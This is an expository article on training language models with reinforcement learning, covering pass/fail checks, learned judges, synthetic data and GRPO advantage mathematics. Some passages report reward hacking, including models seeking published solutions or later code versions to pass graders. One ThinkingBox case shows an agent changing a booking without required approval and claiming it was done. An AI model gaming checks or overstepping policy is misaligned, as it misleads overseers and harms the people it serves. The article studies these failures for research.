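# Pass/fail rewards, learned judges and synthetic data for training language models on tasks they do poorly

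## How reinforcement learning grades a language model's attempts

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts at a task. The model produces an attempt, something outside the model grades it, and the training program adjusts the model to make attempts like the well-graded ones more likely. The simpler alternative, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to reproduce solutions that a person or another model has written. Developers use both methods after pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict ordinary text.

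A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, assigning a probability to every token that could come next. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both change these probabilities. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies a task and a finished solution, and training raises the probability of each token of that solution, given the task and the tokens before it. Reinforcement learning needs a task and some way to grade whatever the model produces, but no finished solution.

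*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with one formula. Each update raises or lowers the probability of each token in some text, and a weight sets the direction and size of the change. In supervised fine-tuning the weight is always 1. In reinforcement learning it depends on the reward and can be negative, so training can make bad attempts less likely as well as good ones more likely. Reinforcement learning also uses text that the model has just produced, while supervised fine-tuning uses text that existed beforehand.

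### Sampling, grading and updating

Researchers call the model in training the *policy*, because it works as a rule for choosing outputs. A *rollout* is one complete attempt by the policy at a task. Training repeats a short loop. The policy produces several rollouts for each task in a batch, and these differ because the sampling program draws each token at random according to the policy's probabilities. A grader gives each rollout a number, called the reward. The training program then changes the policy's parameters slightly, and later rollouts come from the changed policy. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes training the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question, for a total of more than five million rollouts.

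A success should change the policy more if the policy rarely solves the question than if it always does. *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced and Guo and colleagues used, therefore samples a group of rollouts for the same task and compares each rollout's reward with the group's average. The difference, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, is the rollout's *advantage*. Training makes the tokens of a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. In the basic version, every token in a rollout has the same advantage, so training reinforces unnecessary steps in a successful attempt along with the useful ones.

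### One task, ten tests

A small programming puzzle shows what the different graders return. It comes from HumanEval, a set of 164 problems on which Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. The task is to write a function that reverses an encoding. The encoding splits a string into groups of three letters and moves each group's first letter to the group's end. If the last group has fewer than three letters, it stays unchanged, so "abcde" becomes "bcade".

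Suppose the puzzle comes with ten tests, each pairing an encoded string with its original, and the policy makes three attempts. (HumanEval problems have 7.7 tests on average.) Attempt A is correct and passes all ten. Attempt B moves the letters back correctly but also swaps the letters in a leftover group of two, so it fails the three tests whose strings end in such a group and passes the other seven. Attempt C moves the letters the wrong way and fails all ten.

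An *automatic check* is a program that decides pass or fail. Here it runs each attempt on the ten encoded strings and compares the outputs with the originals. Under a *pass/fail reward*, also called a binary reward, an attempt must pass all ten tests to succeed. A gets 1, while B and C both get 0, even though B was nearly right. Training on rewards from automatic checks is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR.

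Such a check can pass a wrong attempt (a *false positive*) or reject a correct one (a *false negative*). B would be a false positive if none of the ten strings happened to end in a group of two. Chen and colleagues warned of false negatives in their training problems, where some prompts didn't fully specify a function's behaviour and the tests could penalize a valid solution.

A *learned judge* is a model that scores an attempt without a known answer for comparison. Given the puzzle and the three programs but no tests, a judge might return 0.9 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.3 for C. It might also put B above A because B has neater comments. Some judges are *reward models*, which output a single number and usually learn to do so from pairs of better and worse answers. Others are ordinary language models prompted to give a grade. The prompt may contain a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. *A Cheap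 Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how a judge assesses each criterion and the training system combines the results into one reward. A rubric for the puzzle could include "leaves a short last group unchanged", and a judge applying this criterion correctly would catch the mistake in B. Learned judges are attractive because they can grade work that nobody can write tests for, such as an essay.

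In imitation, a stronger model writes a decoding function, and supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in that function. This training doesn't grade or use attempts A, B and C, so it doesn't address the mistake in B. Model-written solutions are *synthetic data*, a term that also covers new tasks written by a model or a program, such as twenty more ciphers with tests. The stronger model's solution may be wrong, so the ten tests are still useful, but they filter solutions before training instead of providing a reward during it.

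Which of these signals can help depends heavily on how often the policy already succeeds. The *success rate*, p, is the probability that one rollout of the current policy passes. Chen and colleagues estimated that the 12-billion-parameter Codex had a success rate of 0.005 on this puzzle, or one pass in 200 attempts, and rates of 0.17 and 0.9 on two other HumanEval puzzles. Today's leading models solve the cipher easily, but each has other tasks on which its success rate is about as low as Codex's was on this one.

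A related measure, *pass@k*, is the probability that at least one of k rollouts passes. When p is 0.005, pass@k equals 1 − 0.995^k, which is 8% for 16 rollouts and 39% for 100. Researchers can only estimate p, and putting an estimate into that formula gives a biased result. Chen and colleagues therefore sampled 200 rollouts per problem, counted how many passed, and calculated the chance that a random selection of k from the 200 would include at least one that passed. A model with a low success rate and a high pass@100 can do the task, but not reliably.

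### Binary or graded, automatic or learned

People often treat "pass/fail" and "automatic" as the same property, and likewise "scored" and "learned". They are separate choices, and all four combinations exist:

| | Binary | Graded |
|---|---|---|
| **Automatic check** | 1 if all ten tests pass, otherwise 0 | Share of tests passed: 0.7 for attempt B |
| **Learned judge** | A model answers yes or no to "Is this program correct?" | A model gives the program a score between 0 and 1 |

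An automatic grader can give partial credit. *Anchor* (2026) describes one for agents that work in business software. A program, with no model involved, runs checks on the final state of the system. Each check returns pass, fail or not applicable, and a formula combines the results into a single decimal reward. A learned judge, on the other hand, can be trained on binary labels. Guo and colleagues trained their safety judge on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled only "safe" or "unsafe", while their helpfulness judge learned from pairs of responses and gives a score.

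The same judge can be more accurate when its scores are continuous rather than discrete. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), Qwen 3.6 35B compared 500 pairs of recorded robot attempts. It picked the better attempt 70.8% of the time when it gave discrete scores and 87.4% of the time under a method that reads continuous scores from it. This test involved no training, so it doesn't show how much a policy would gain from the finer scores.

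Another case falls between the two rows of the table. When the correct answer is known but can be worded in many ways, a language model can decide whether the policy's answer matches it. This *comparison model* serves as a check, and its task is much easier than a learned judge's because it is given the correct answer.

Grading by degrees matters because it can distinguish between failed attempts. A *sparse* reward seldom distinguishes one attempt from another. On a hard task a pass/fail reward is sparse, because nearly every attempt gets 0. The share of tests passed is *denser*, since it separates B from C although both fail. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) uses "sparse" in a related sense, for a reward that arrives only at the end of an attempt and doesn't show which steps earned it. In that sense the share of tests passed is also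 sparse, and only a grader that scores the steps along the way avoids the problem.

### From human preferences to checkable answers

Learned rewards came into wide use first. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how they trained OpenAI's InstructGPT, building on earlier work with summaries and video games. They hired 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning and then ranked the model's outputs on about 33,000 prompts. They used the rankings to train a reward model to predict which output the contractors would prefer, then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. Contractors preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Because the reward was based on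 preference, an incorrect answer could still score well if it was the kind contractors liked.

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name RLVR in November 2024 and presented the method as a simplification of earlier work. The method kept the general scheme but replaced the reward model with a verification function, which gave a fixed reward, set to 10, for a verified answer and 0 for anything else. The gains were modest. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 8-billion-parameter model went from 84.3% to 87.6%, and the 70-billion one stayed at 93.5%. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reported a much larger gain two months later. To train R1-Zero, DeepSeek took a pretrained model, skipped supervised fine-tuning, and rewarded correct final answers along with a required format. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, the share of single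 attempts that were correct rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek avoided learned judges for these reasoning tasks, chiefly out of concern about *reward hacking*, in which a policy raises the measured reward without doing the intended task. The better-known R1 also went through supervised fine-tuning, and its last stage of training used reward models for helpfulness and safety.

Mixtures like R1's are now normal. Microsoft AI (2026) combined task-specific feedback, tool use and signals about human preference and safety in the reinforcement learning of its model MAI-Thinking-1. Lambert (2026), in the December lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, describes runs across about a million environments, meaning tasks in which a model acts with tools and receives a grade. Reinforcement learning has also grown relative to pretraining. It took about 5% as many processor-hours as pretraining for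 R1, more than 1.7 times as many for Beam, released in October 2026, and about four times as many, by Lambert's estimate, for Inkling 2 Small, released in November. These ratios overstate reinforcement learning's share of the computation, because much of its time goes into generating rollouts, which uses the processors less fully. Some developers also train separate specialist models first, each with its own rewards, and then train a single final model to match all of them.

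### Why hard tasks are the problem

Guo and colleagues attribute their results to hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power. The first two are difficult to combine, because all of these reward signals are weakest on the tasks the model does poorly, which are the ones worth training on.

When GRPO samples 16 rollouts per task on the cipher, where p is 0.005, about 92 groups in 100 have no passing rollout. Every reward in such a group is 0, which is also the group's average, so the rewards contribute nothing to the update, however accurate the tests are. On the puzzle with a success rate of 0.17, only about 5 groups in 100 have no passing rollout.

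A learned judge would still give those failed attempts different scores, but the differences are less trustworthy on hard material. Judges learn from labels, and labels become less accurate as the work gets harder to assess. *DeepSeekMath* puts the error rate at about 20% in PRM800K, a collection of judgments on mathematical reasoning by well-trained annotators. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because it reinforces whatever the judge rewards, including outputs it rewards by mistake. Guo and colleagues expect a policy to find more of these mistakes the longer training runs.

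Imitation avoids the policy's failures only if another source, such as a stronger model, can supply a correct solution. A model already at the frontier may have no stronger model to learn from, and collecting its own successes at the cipher takes roughly 200 attempts for each one. It is hard even to know whether a task is worth that many attempts. When Chen and colleagues assembled problems for supervised fine-tuning, they had Codex attempt each one 100 times and discarded any it never solved, because they could not tell whether such a problem was too hard or ambiguous. That filter would have discarded a sound problem as hard for Codex as the cipher about three times in five.

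## Why some fine-tuning teams choose pass/fail rewards

Most reasons teams give for pass/fail rewards are objections to learned judges. DeepSeek kept such judges out of R1-Zero's training on mathematics, code and logic for two reasons. Its researchers had observed that policies hack learned judges in large training runs, and retraining a judge takes computing power and complicates the process. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that when the company used reward models to train R1 on general requests, longer training against human-preference scores could also lead to hacking, so it used those scores in only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. The paper gives no figure for the computing power that retraining a judge takes.

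Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026) are more concerned about noise. In *Mellum 2 Technical Report*, they describe training Mellum 2, a 12-billion-parameter coding model from the software company JetBrains. They chose RLVR because every task in their training set had an unambiguous automatic check, so they didn't need a separate reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal". The gradient is the calculated change to the model's parameters. A noisy judge gives different scores to equally good attempts, and GRPO turns any difference in scores within a group into an update. If all 16 attempts at a task are equally wrong, the update comes entirely from the judge's noise.

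This worry is plausible, but Kojic and colleagues state it without testing it. Their training also used more than pass/fail rewards. On JetBrains' own coding tasks, the reward was the share of tests passed, and the grading system included a language model for free-form answers.

### A database check as the reward

Microsoft's ThinkingBox measures performance on office work instead of mathematics. It is a test environment in which an agent, a model that acts through software tools, serves a simulated customer or employee. *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a traveller who wants a quiet hotel room. At the start, the booking lists no special requests and a support ticket is open. The agent has to ask for the booking reference, add the request and resolve the ticket. A program then compares the final database with the expected one, so an agent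 that only tells the traveller the request is in place fails.

The check doesn't grade the steps an agent takes, because requiring a fixed order could reject valid attempts in which the agent reads the ticket first, skips an unnecessary lookup or retries after an error. It does count unwanted changes against the agent, such as an edit to another customer's record. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) defines the verdict as a product, V = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ, in which each c is a single check worth 0 or 1, so one failed check fails the whole attempt. V is also the reward, which the agent receives only at the end of an attempt. For 30 of the benchmark's 507 tasks, the checks include yes-or-no questions that a language model answers about the agent's final message, such as whether it warned that the quiet room depends on availability.

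Microsoft used this reward to train Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, for 50 steps of GRPO. In October 2026 it released the training code with the AI company Hugging Face. According to PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), an account by a Korean developer community, the team first ran the untrained model several times on candidate tasks. It kept 187 tasks on which the model sometimes passed and sometimes failed, none of them from the benchmark. The team then compared the model before and after training, with 20 attempts at each benchmark task:

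| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempts that passed | 51.7% | 60.8% |
| Tasks passed in all 20 attempts | 38 | 107 |
| Tasks passed at least once in 20 attempts | 453 | 446 |

*ThinkingBox* (2026), a later Microsoft post, describes a benchmark task in which a traveller asks to move a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a deluxe room. Company policy allows this change only with a manager's approval. The untrained model made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts and told the traveller it was done. The trained model left the booking and payments unchanged in all 20.

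The 9-point gain on single attempts is large compared with the standard error of about 1.6 points on each figure. The gain in repeatable success is less certain. The counts of 38 and 107 come from a recount after the paper appeared. The recount gives the untrained model 38 tasks, or 7.5%, while the paper reported 10.9%. It is also unclear how far the skill transferred. The October announcement described the benchmark as covering different domains from the training tasks, but PyTorchKR points out that the documentation released with the code describes new tasks in the same domains. Microsoft has not published the 187 training tasks, so outsiders can't check.

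All these figures compare the trained model with its untrained version. They show that a pass/fail reward worked, but not that a learned judge or partial credit would have worked less well.

### The argument for automatic checks

The general argument for pass/fail rewards is that a check's verdict doesn't depend on any model's ability. The ten tests for the cipher puzzle are as accurate on a brilliant program as on a clumsy one. A learned judge has to assess the work itself, so a policy that keeps improving may eventually produce work the judge can't assess. The argument follows from how checks work and needs no experiment, although a check can still have faults.

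Checks are also repeatable if engineers build them carefully. ThinkingBox starts every attempt from a fresh copy of the records, because changes left over from one attempt could affect the verdict on the next. Mellum 2's grading system gives 0 to an answer it cannot score, but it tries again if the checking service is down, so that a server fault doesn't count as a wrong answer.

A check is cheap to run but often expensive to write. Barber and Denain, in an article for the research organisation Epoch AI, drew on interviews with 18 people at AI developers and at the start-ups that sell them training environments. Several interviewees put the usual price of one task, including its grader, at $200 to $2,000. The article also cites the company Mechanize's estimate that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during training. If that is right, a team that saves money on a task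 but gets a faulty grader can easily waste more on computing than it saved.

The most ambitious argument for pass/fail rewards is that a check can reward a solution that no available model could have written or even recognised as correct. Imitation can't do this, and *DeepSeek-R1* gives this as a reason for skipping it, hypothesising that a model that copies human reasoning can do no better than its examples and may never try routes that people don't use. R1-Zero's results are consistent with this hypothesis but don't isolate the effect of removing imitation, because DeepSeek changed other things too. The same paper reports that smaller models trained on R1's outputs did better than their ordinary versions, so imitation can work well when there is a stronger model to copy.

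Some pass/fail checks can reward a solution that nobody had before. A proof checker needs only the statement to be proved. The cipher's tests need only the encoder, because a program can encode any string and check that the decoder returns the original. Other checks require someone to have already worked out the result, though not necessarily how to reach it. An answer match needs the answer, and ThinkingBox needs the correct final database.

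### A sound check and some successes

The argument fails if the check accepts wrong answers or if the policy never passes it. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for customers training o4-mini on their own tasks, makes these requirements more specific. Qualified experts should agree on the answers when working independently with the same information as the model. If they don't, the task may be too ambiguous, and a check based on one expert's answer will reject another's. The task must also suit one of the available graders.

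The model's scores before training should also vary, because a model that always gets the minimum or maximum score gains nothing from training. The model must also succeed sometimes. OpenAI warns that this method can't raise a success rate of 0%.

Finally, a model should rarely be able to pass by guessing. A model that guesses on four-option questions passes a quarter of the time, and training then reinforces whatever reasoning came before the lucky guess. OpenAI suggests adding more categories or asking for open-ended answers.

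The guide offers these conditions as advice and reports no experiments to support them. They aren't an endorsement of pass/fail rewards, and the guide's worked example gives half the reward for an exact match on a label and half for a language model's score of the explanation. OpenAI's *Graders*, a companion guide, says partial credit sometimes helps and advises customers to prefer a smooth score to "a pass/fail stamp". OpenAI is closing the platform. New customers can't join, and existing ones can start training jobs only for the coming months.

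Barber and Denain interviewed people who buy and build training tasks. The interviewees' top priority was that a model should get a high reward only if it solved the task. One described models that searched for a published solution, or looked at later versions of a code repository that already contained the fix. Another said that protecting a grader against such tricks takes many rounds of revision.

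Several interviewees also wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Codex's 0.5% pass rate on the cipher is below the first threshold and gives slightly less than an even chance of a success in 128 attempts. One founder said that a task with a 0% pass rate may be impossible unless another person has solved it without seeing the answer. One interviewee would still include some tasks at 0%, because a model that improves on easier tasks can start to solve them. These are practitioners' working rules, and the article doesn't test them.

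ThinkingBox offers some evidence that early successes matter. Li and colleagues also trained a much weaker model, Qwen3.5-9B, whose overall pass rate rose from 5.7% to 13.3%. Its pass rate rose from 19.9% to 41.9% on retail tasks, but only from 2.3% to 3.4% on support tasks at a consulting firm. This difference could also come from the mix of training tasks.

Some teams have found pass/fail rewards too sparse for their model. AfterQuery, a company that sells training data, rewarded the share of tests passed when it trained a model that was initially weak at command-line tasks. Surge AI, another data company, began with pass/fail rewards. It then added supervised fine-tuning, so that the model could do more of the tasks, and switched to separate rewards for each criterion. Both companies sell what they describe, but their reports of sparse rewards are consistent with how GRPO works.

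A team can measure a pass rate in an afternoon, but a check's faults may stay hidden until a policy exploits them. In *Putting Task Expertise into RL*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to turn questions into database queries. The obvious check runs the model's query and compares its result with a reference query's, but queries with different meanings can return the same rows. For example, "all customers" and "customers who ordered this year" give the same list if every customer in the test database ordered this year. The team changed the reward and used training data that experts had verified, and the resulting model exceeded human accuracy on the task. A policy can also learn to produce wrong answers that pass when a model compares them with a known correct answer.

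### Tasks without a check

The main objection to relying on automatic checks is that many valuable tasks don't have them. A researcher told Barber and Denain that even in programming, many solutions may pass the tests while some make better design trade-offs. A pass/fail reward scores them all the same. Jaloza (2026) argues in *Continuous improvement of agents and the evolution of evaluations* that reference answers capture only a limited part of what agents produce, and that domain experts should write and refine rubrics instead. Jaloza is writing about evaluation, but a reward based on reference answers has the same limitation. For rich, open-ended answers, OpenAI advises using another language model as the grader.

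Training only on checkable tasks improved R1-Zero's mathematics but left it limited at writing and open-domain questions. Its answers were also hard to read, and some mixed English and Chinese. When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a reward for keeping to one language. The reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer readable answers.

The projects that report success with automatic checks chose tasks that suited those checks. ThinkingBox's builders removed tasks whose goals were ambiguous or whose outcomes they couldn't verify, and JetBrains used RLVR because its training tasks had checks. So their results don't show how much of a programmer's or a support agent's job automatic checks can cover.

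That share can grow, because some tasks that seem to need a learned judge can be graded pass/fail with more setup. For a conversation about a quiet room, someone can set up a database and specify what it should contain afterwards. One founder told Barber and Denain to expect rapid growth in training on office workflows, because AI developers concentrate on work that is both valuable and easy to quantify. Barber and Denain consider supervised fine-tuning more practical for tasks where good attempts are easy to produce but a reliable grader is hard to build.

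## How a pass/fail reward changes a model, and when it teaches nothing

With a pass/fail reward, GRPO's advantages depend only on how many attempts in the group pass. Suppose the policy makes G attempts at a task and a fraction q of them pass. The average reward is then q, and the standard deviation of the rewards is √(q(1 − q)). A pass is 1 − q above the average and a failure is q below it. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives the two advantages:

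- Pass: (1 − q) / √(q(1 − q)) = √((1 − q) / q)
- Failure: −q / √(q(1 − q)) = −√(q / (1 − q))

If one attempt in 16 passes, q is 0.0625. The pass gets an advantage of √15, or 3.87, and each of the 15 failures gets −0.26. If eight pass and eight fail, the advantages are 1 and −1. If 15 pass, the failure gets −3.87. The rarer result gets the advantage with the larger absolute value, and the advantages in a group add up to zero.

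Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derived the same formulas with the true success rate p in place of q. GRPO mostly reinforces the few passes on a hard task and mostly penalizes the few failures on an easy one. A lone pass gets a large advantage, but the overall update is about twice as large in an evenly split group, because the positive advantages total 8 with eight passes and only 3.87 with one.

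GRPO also limits how far a token's probability can move before the policy makes new attempts. In *DAPO*, a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that this limit mainly holds back unlikely tokens. Under the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, so a rare but useful step needs about 22 rounds of training to reach 0.5. Yu and colleagues raised the upper limit to 28%, which cuts this to about 16 rounds.

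Mroueh also calculated what repeated updates do to the success rate. In an idealized version of GRPO, where each round finds the best possible policy for its objective, the odds of passing after round n are:

pₙ / (1 − pₙ) = p₀ / (1 − p₀) × exp(1 / (β√(pₙ₋₁(1 − pₙ₋₁) + ε)))

Here p₀ is the starting success rate, β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The formula multiplies the starting odds by an exponential that is always greater than 1, so training raises the odds unless they start at zero, in which case they stay there. Real training is less favourable because it relies on a sample of attempts instead of the exact value of p, and it can't reinforce a pass that isn't in the sample.

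### When every attempt gets the same verdict

For a group in which every attempt gets the same verdict, the formula gives 0 divided by 0, and GRPO programs set the advantage to zero. The probability that all G attempts pass is p^G, and the probability that all fail is (1 − p)^G. A group is therefore mixed, and contributes to the update, with probability 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G:

| Success rate p | Mixed groups, G = 4 | Mixed groups, G = 16 | Mixed groups, G = 64 |
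|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 34% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 3.9% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.001 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 6.2% |

The formula is symmetrical, so a task with a success rate of 0.99 produces as many wasted groups as one with a rate of 0.01. Training on a fixed set of tasks therefore tends to run out of signal, because the policy masters the easier tasks and never learns from the hardest ones.

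When every attempt at a question gets the same verdict, the model gets no update from that question, and this happens more often than its average success rate suggests. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this for Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, with two attempts per question. The average success rate was 32.5%. If every question had that rate, both attempts would get the same verdict 56% of the time. The actual figure was 90%, because the model always failed 57.5% of the questions and always passed 22.5%. In a training run with four attempts per question, 69% of the 800 groups of attempts gave no update, and in most of those every attempt failed.

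These wasted groups take up a lot of training time. *No Prompt Left Behind* (Le, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) reports that between 30% and 99% of the groups in a batch were uniform, depending on the model, the problems and the stage of training. In its preliminary tests, generating the attempts took about half the time of each training step.

In the worst case, an entire training run teaches the model nothing. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, describes a first serious attempt at reinforcement learning in which the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps. The task was far beyond the base model, so every attempt failed and no group produced an update. Verma found no bug. The remedy was to start with an easier task and gradually increase the difficulty. The case illustrates the mechanism, but Verma doesn't name the task or the model,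 and one case doesn't show how common such failures are.

A model can also be learning even when most steps show a reward of zero. Verma trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, with eight attempts per problem, and about 70% of the steps showed zero reward and zero loss. Verma thought the run looked broken and wrote the order to stop it. But the average reward in the remaining steps was 0.48, and the model was learning steadily from them. The average reward alone can't distinguish these two runs early on. Verma recommends logging the share of groups in which every attempt passes and the share in which every attempt fails, and deciding before launch how many steps without a mixed group are enough to stop the run.

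A team can also test a task before training on it. If 300 attempts produce no pass, the success rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Before concluding that the model can't do the task, the team should check that the token limit lets attempts finish. In Verma's first run on Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining numbers to reach a target, a limit of 256 tokens cut off every attempt before it could earn a score. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the same puzzle was nearly solved.

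### One verdict for thousands of tokens

Even a mixed group provides little information. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The average information in a pass/fail verdict is at most:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass/fail verdict provides 1 bit on average when the pass rate p is 0.5, but only 0.08 bits when p is 0.01, because the policy nearly always fails and another failure is expected. A pass on that task would provide 6.6 bits, but it happens on average once in 100 attempts. The essay *bits per sample* compares this with supervised learning, where every example includes the correct answer and provides −log₂ p bits. If a one-token answer has a probability of 0.01, its example always provides 6.6 bits. Worked solutions are therefore most informative on tasks the policy nearly always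 fails, where verdicts provide little information.

A pass/fail reward provides less information per token when attempts are longer. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates the amount for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, on software and research tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. If each attempt takes about a million output tokens, which the article considers a reasonable guess, the reward provides less than one bit per million tokens. Pretraining, by contrast, gets a training signal from every token. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) explains that pretraining also takes less computing time per token, because a model can process existing text much faster than it can generate new text.

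These figures are upper limits on the amount of information and don't measure its usefulness. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on about 5.3 million attempts, so the verdicts on its answers contained at most 5.3 million bits, or two-thirds of a megabyte. That was still enough for its large gain on the 2024 AIME. Much of the information in a supervised example concerns wording and style, while a verdict records only whether the attempt succeeded. The comparison is a good argument that verdicts are an inefficient way to teach a model something new, but a weaker argument against using them to select among things it can already do.

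A verdict also doesn't show which tokens led to it, a problem called *credit assignment*. Because GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, a pass also reinforces any pointless steps. Over many groups, this partly averages out. A pointless step appears about as often in failed attempts as in successful ones, so the increases and decreases in its probability roughly cancel, while the step that solves the task appears mainly in successes. But this averaging needs many passes, and a hard task may produce only one.

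One solution is a *value model*, a second network that predicts from a partly written attempt how likely it is to pass. If the prediction drops from 60% to 10% after one line, training can penalize that line in particular. *VAPO* (2025), also from ByteDance, reports that a system trained with a value model scored 60.4% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 50% for DAPO, which doesn't use one. Both started from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. VAPO also added other techniques, including extra imitation of the policy's own correct attempts, so the value model may not account for the whole difference.

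Value models are hard to train on long attempts. A common setting shrinks the final reward by 5% for each token it moves back through, which leaves 0.6% of it after 100 tokens. VAPO shrinks the reward less on longer attempts. But no setting helps if the policy never passes, because the value model then learns to predict failure at every step and can't tell good steps from bad ones.

### Lucky passes on hard problems

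A rare pass gets a large advantage whether or not the reasoning behind it was sound. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that this matters. It sorted training problems by how often the starting model passed them in eight attempts, then trained Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on each set. Medium problems improved the models most, easy problems gave smaller but stable gains, and hard problems helped least. Adding the hard problems to the easy and medium ones made the results worse.

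"Hard" here means that the model failed all eight attempts, though it could still pass occasionally during training. A second experiment varied the number of attempts used to select problems. Training worked better on problems the model had solved at least once in four attempts than on those it had solved at least once in two, and extending this to eight attempts helped again in almost every case. The added problems were harder but still solvable, so difficulty itself wasn't the obstacle. Training on the unsolved problems gave erratic results.

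To see what was going wrong, the researchers trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on one problem at a time, using ten problems from each set. Training on a single easy or medium problem usually preserved or improved the model's accuracy on other mathematics problems. Some hard problems helped too, but many sharply reduced accuracy, in some cases below that of the untrained model. One of the harmful problems was a geometry question about parallel lines and a labelled angle. The model wrote only the answer, 40. Because the answer was right, the attempt passed, and training reinforced giving answers without reasoning.

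Training on a single problem exaggerates this effect, because there are no updates from other problems to counteract it. Ten problems per set is a small sample, and these models are small by current standards. Still, the mechanism follows from the advantage formula. If the only pass in a group of 16 is a lucky guess, GRPO gives it an advantage of 3.87. If eight of the 16 passed, a lucky guess among them would get an advantage of 1, and the other seven passes would also contribute to the update.

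The policy learns nothing from a hard problem if no attempt passes. If a few attempts pass for bad reasons, the policy learns the wrong thing even as the reward curve rises.

### Getting more from each group

The simplest remedy is to make more attempts per task. With 64 attempts instead of 16, the share of mixed groups at a success rate of 0.01 rises from 15% to 47%. The improvement is smaller than it looks, because the number of passes at a given success rate depends only on the total number of attempts. A batch of 6,400 attempts at that rate contains about 64 passes, whether it is split into 400 groups of 16 or 100 groups of 64, and nearly all of those passes fall in mixed groups either way. Larger groups mostly shift computing power from trying more tasks to making more attempts at each one, which makes sense when good tasks are scarce.

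DAPO instead discards uniform groups and keeps generating groups for new tasks until the batch is full of mixed ones, a method it calls *dynamic sampling*. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and added their changes to GRPO one at a time. Dynamic sampling came last and raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any single change. Total training time hardly changed, because the policy needed fewer steps and the longest attempts in a batch largely determine how long generation takes.

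That trade-off depends on how often the policy passes. Le and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen3-8B-Base on the same problems and compared GRPO with dynamic sampling, which discards uniform groups. At first the model solved about 2% of the problems in a batch, so filling one batch with mixed groups took about 50 times as many attempts. With 1.5 times GRPO's total attempts, dynamic sampling completed 32 updates to GRPO's 1,056, and its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 35.1%, against 49.9% for GRPO. When run for the same number of updates as GRPO, it used 5.3 times as many attempts and reached 49.6%, so discarding uniform groups did not improve this model's accuracy.

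Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Learning from Hard Prompts*. They calculate that on hard tasks, dynamic sampling increases the average penalty for a failure but barely changes the average reward for a pass. With 16 attempts, the average penalty grows by a factor of 1.26 when the success rate is 0.1. When the success rate is 0.01, their formula gives a factor of about 7.

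The calculation is correct but less worrying than it sounds. The average penalty grows only because the discarded failures, which had an advantage of zero, are no longer included in the average. Within any mixed group, the pass still gets an advantage of 3.87 and each failure still gets −0.26.

Gan and colleagues' remedy is still worth considering. It doubles the advantage of each pass in groups where fewer than half the attempts pass. On Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base, this raised average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks by about 5 points over the best of three other methods, including DAPO. They compared the best checkpoint (saved version) from each run, which can make a method with fluctuating results look better than it is. The remedy also doubles the advantage of lucky guesses that pass in these groups, but any harm from this didn't outweigh the gain in these tests.

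### Learning from groups that agree

Another approach is to stop comparing attempts with their group's average. Nie and colleagues gave every pass an advantage of 1 and every failure −1, whatever the rest of the group did. An all-fail group then pushes the policy away from all of its attempts, and an all-pass group reinforces all of them. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K for 200 steps and repeated most of the set-ups with seven random seeds:

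| | Group average as baseline | Fixed advantages of 1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 attempts per question | 28.4% | 73.8% |
| 8 attempts per question | 81.7% | 85.8% |

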